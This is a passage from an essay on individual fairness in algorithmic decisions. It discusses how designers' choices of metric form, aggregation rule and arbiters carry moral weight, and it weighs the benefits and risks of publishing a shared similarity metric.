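| Who judges | One or more arbiters | A panel | A judge or panel | Whoever picks the cases or writes a rule |
| Question | Who is more like whom? | How far apart are these two? | Do these odds differ too much? | Which cases are alike? |
| Facts on display | The file, plus any facts the arbiter obtains | Those the organiser selects | Records and odds | Recorded features |
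| Form of the metric | Triangle inequality or a matrix | None; someone picks comparison sets | A matrix or none | A matrix |
| Disagreement | Smallest distance, or random error | Random error | A required share of objections | Random error |
| Scale | Numerical answers, or frequency of mistakes | Numerical answers | Gaps the judge objects to | Units of the data, or a formula |

Designers make most of the choices in the table, and some of these look technical but have moral consequences. Suppose an arbiter says only that Ana, who scored 70 after 10 hours of coaching, and Ben, who scored 80 after 20, are exactly alike. If the designer has chosen a Mahalanobis distance over those two features, her answer fixes the whole metric except for its scale. The only such distance that puts Ana and Ben at 0 without putting everyone at 0 is the one that FACE learned earlier, which compares students on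 their score minus their hours of coaching. It also puts Ana at distance 0 from a student who scored 90 after 30 hours. The arbiter might disagree, perhaps because she thinks that coaching helps less at the top of the scale, but the designer's choice of a Mahalanobis distance means that her answer about Ana and Ben forces this result.

The rule for combining answers can matter just as much. If three arbiters put two applicants 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 apart, the smallest answer is 0.1, the median is 0.2 and the average is 0.3. The person who picks the rule can therefore triple the permitted gap in the applicants' odds by using the average instead of the smallest answer, without changing any arbiter's opinion.

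The choice of which facts to show an arbiter can rule out a moral position. An arbiter who can't see race can't judge that a Black applicant who scored 1250 is similar to a white applicant who scored 1400 because of unequal access to test preparation. Fleisher makes a related criticism of Yurochkin and colleagues' method, which he describes as requiring the same result for two people who differ only in a protected attribute. Under that requirement, a college that adds points for Black applicants counts as unfair. He thinks this gives up a main advantage of "fairness through awareness", though he doesn't weigh that loss against the method's other merits.

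Researchers who avoid one of these choices usually have to make another. Kim and colleagues, for example, choose comparison sets instead of a form for the metric.

### Who may choose the arbiter

If the right metric is the one that fair-minded people would give, somebody has to decide who is fair-minded, and that person needs a view of fairness first. Fleisher's circularity problem therefore also applies to choosing these people. A test for bias would help to exclude some candidates, but whoever writes the test needs a view of fairness too.

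The decision-maker is the easiest to ask but has the clearest conflict of interest. In the earlier loan example, the lender saved money whenever the panel increased the distance between two applicants. A lender that can't change the metric may still be able to choose arbiters who see large differences between people.

Choosing panelists for their knowledge of the task creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Everyone on the panel Ilvento suggests for screening software engineers already works in or for the industry, so the panel would include nobody kept out by the industry's current standards. Adding rejected applicants would correct this but make the panel somewhat less expert, and those applicants also have an interest in the result.

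Another option is to ask everyone the metric will affect. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, applies Rawls's early idea that rules are fair if people agree to them knowing that the same rules will apply to everyone. If loan applicants all accept a metric, they have at least a presumptive reason to accept decisions that follow it. But applicants know roughly where they stand, and a metric that sets strong borrowers far apart from weak ones helps the strong borrowers and hurts the weak ones, so unanimous agreement is unlikely.

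Rawls later proposed that we imagine people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Cerbone suggests that a learning algorithm might operate behind such a veil because it has no self to favour, though he concedes that this isn't self-evident. This is a weak point in his case because, even if the algorithm has no interests, it learns from people who know their own race, income and occupation, and their answers can reflect all three. Cerbone also warns designers against leaving the decision entirely to society, because designers need their own notion of fairness.

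None of these groups has an obvious right to decide, and a court or legislature faces the same problem when it chooses who will judge others. Waldron's idea of equal concern excludes some arrangements. He distinguishes between taking a person's interests into account and merely noticing them before deciding to give them no weight. If a bank recruits its panel only from current borrowers, people it has refused can reasonably say that it merely noticed their interests. A regulator could reduce this danger by choosing the arbiters itself, publishing its reasons and replacing arbiters who fail later tests. People who object to the metric would then have someone to hold responsible, though the metric could still be wrong.

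### What changes when the judgment moves

Moving the value judgment achieves something only if it matters who makes the judgment, what they judge or who can examine the result. There are three reasons to think it does matter, although each holds only under certain conditions.

People can often judge a case before they can state a principle. Burton, drawing on the legal scholar Edward Levi, says the common law works this way. Judges form a rule as they compare the facts of cases, and change it as later cases come up. An admissions officer who can't write a formula for weighing illness against grades may still see at once that two students had equally serious interruptions to their schooling. If so, asking her to compare students draws on knowledge that asking her for principles would miss.

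But a judgment about one case doesn't tell us how far to extend it. Burton takes the example of John Peter Zenger, a New York printer tried for libel in 1735. If we agree that the law should protect what Zenger did, we still don't know whether it should protect only the press or all thought and action, because we can describe his conduct narrowly or broadly. The designer who chose a matrix for Ana and Ben made the same kind of decision. Judging cases can also hide a prejudice that stating a principle would expose. A panel member who would never write "prefer applicants from private schools" may show that preference in 200 comparisons. She may notice it and object if the designers show her the weights they inferred from her answers, but otherwise nobody checks the principle those answers imply.

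A published metric also lets people outside the organisation contest the standard, which is one of Ilvento's reasons for learning a metric instead of only training a fair classifier. It separates how similar two applicants are from how much money each would bring in, two questions a lender might prefer to mix. Once a regulator has published a distance of 0.1 between two kinds of applicant, the lender can't justify refusing one of them by claiming that the distance is 0.4.

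This benefit disappears if the lender keeps the metric secret, appoints the arbiters or decides which facts they see. It is also much weaker when the public can't understand the metric. An applicant who reads every number in a large matrix may still not know which one hurt her application. She could ask for the distance between herself and a successful applicant, but only if she can identify that person and learn what was in their file.

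Publishing a metric can even make a disputed judgment harder to challenge, by making it look like a measurement. Westen thinks talk of equality causes confusion and errors in reasoning, partly for a similar reason. Gowder (2023) reports similar charges against the rule of law, including the historian Morton Horwitz's argument that it encourages a way of thinking that "separates law from politics, means from ends, processes from outcomes". If a bank tells a rejected applicant that her distance from a successful one is 0.37, she may be less likely to ask whose opinion that number is based on. To avoid this, the bank would have to publish the choices behind the metric along with the distances.

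The third benefit comes from applying one standard to everybody. *The Rule of Law and Equality* connects general rules with equality between individuals, because such rules prevent a state from supporting hierarchies, especially between groups people are born into. It also argues that the rule of law makes it harder for officials to abuse their power. A metric can do something similar on a smaller scale. If it puts Ana and Ben at distance 0, a loan officer isn't allowed to give Ben better odds because he likes him, and an auditor can prove it if he does. Without a metric, the officer could pick a different reason for each applicant, such as grades for one and experience for the next, and each decision would look reasonable by itself.

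A standard can favour one group even when it is applied equally to everyone. In another of Waldron's examples, only 10% of a city's new police officers are women, partly because fewer women than men meet the minimum height. A metric that included height would treat a short man and a short woman alike, so the system would pass an audit while excluding many women. Westen and Waldron agree that the question is whether officers need to be tall. Waldron adds that equal concern limits which answers are acceptable. A police force could argue that height helps officers do their work, but not that tall officers affirm masculine values, because affirming those values doesn't serve women's interests.

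Gowder describes critics who make the same complaint about race. They argue that if the law must ignore the fact that one race dominates others, it can't respond with affirmative action, so it may reinforce the hierarchy while claiming to treat everyone equally. A single metric has the same defect if it ignores how people acquired their records. Its designers can correct this by taking disadvantage into account, as Fleisher's second university does, while still holding everyone to one standard. The critics' objection therefore applies to particular metrics, not to the use of a common one.

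Sharing a metric also spreads its mistakes. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only about one creditworthy applicant in 3,000 is refused by all five. If a shared metric leads them to make the same mistakes, one in five is refused by every lender and has nowhere else to apply.
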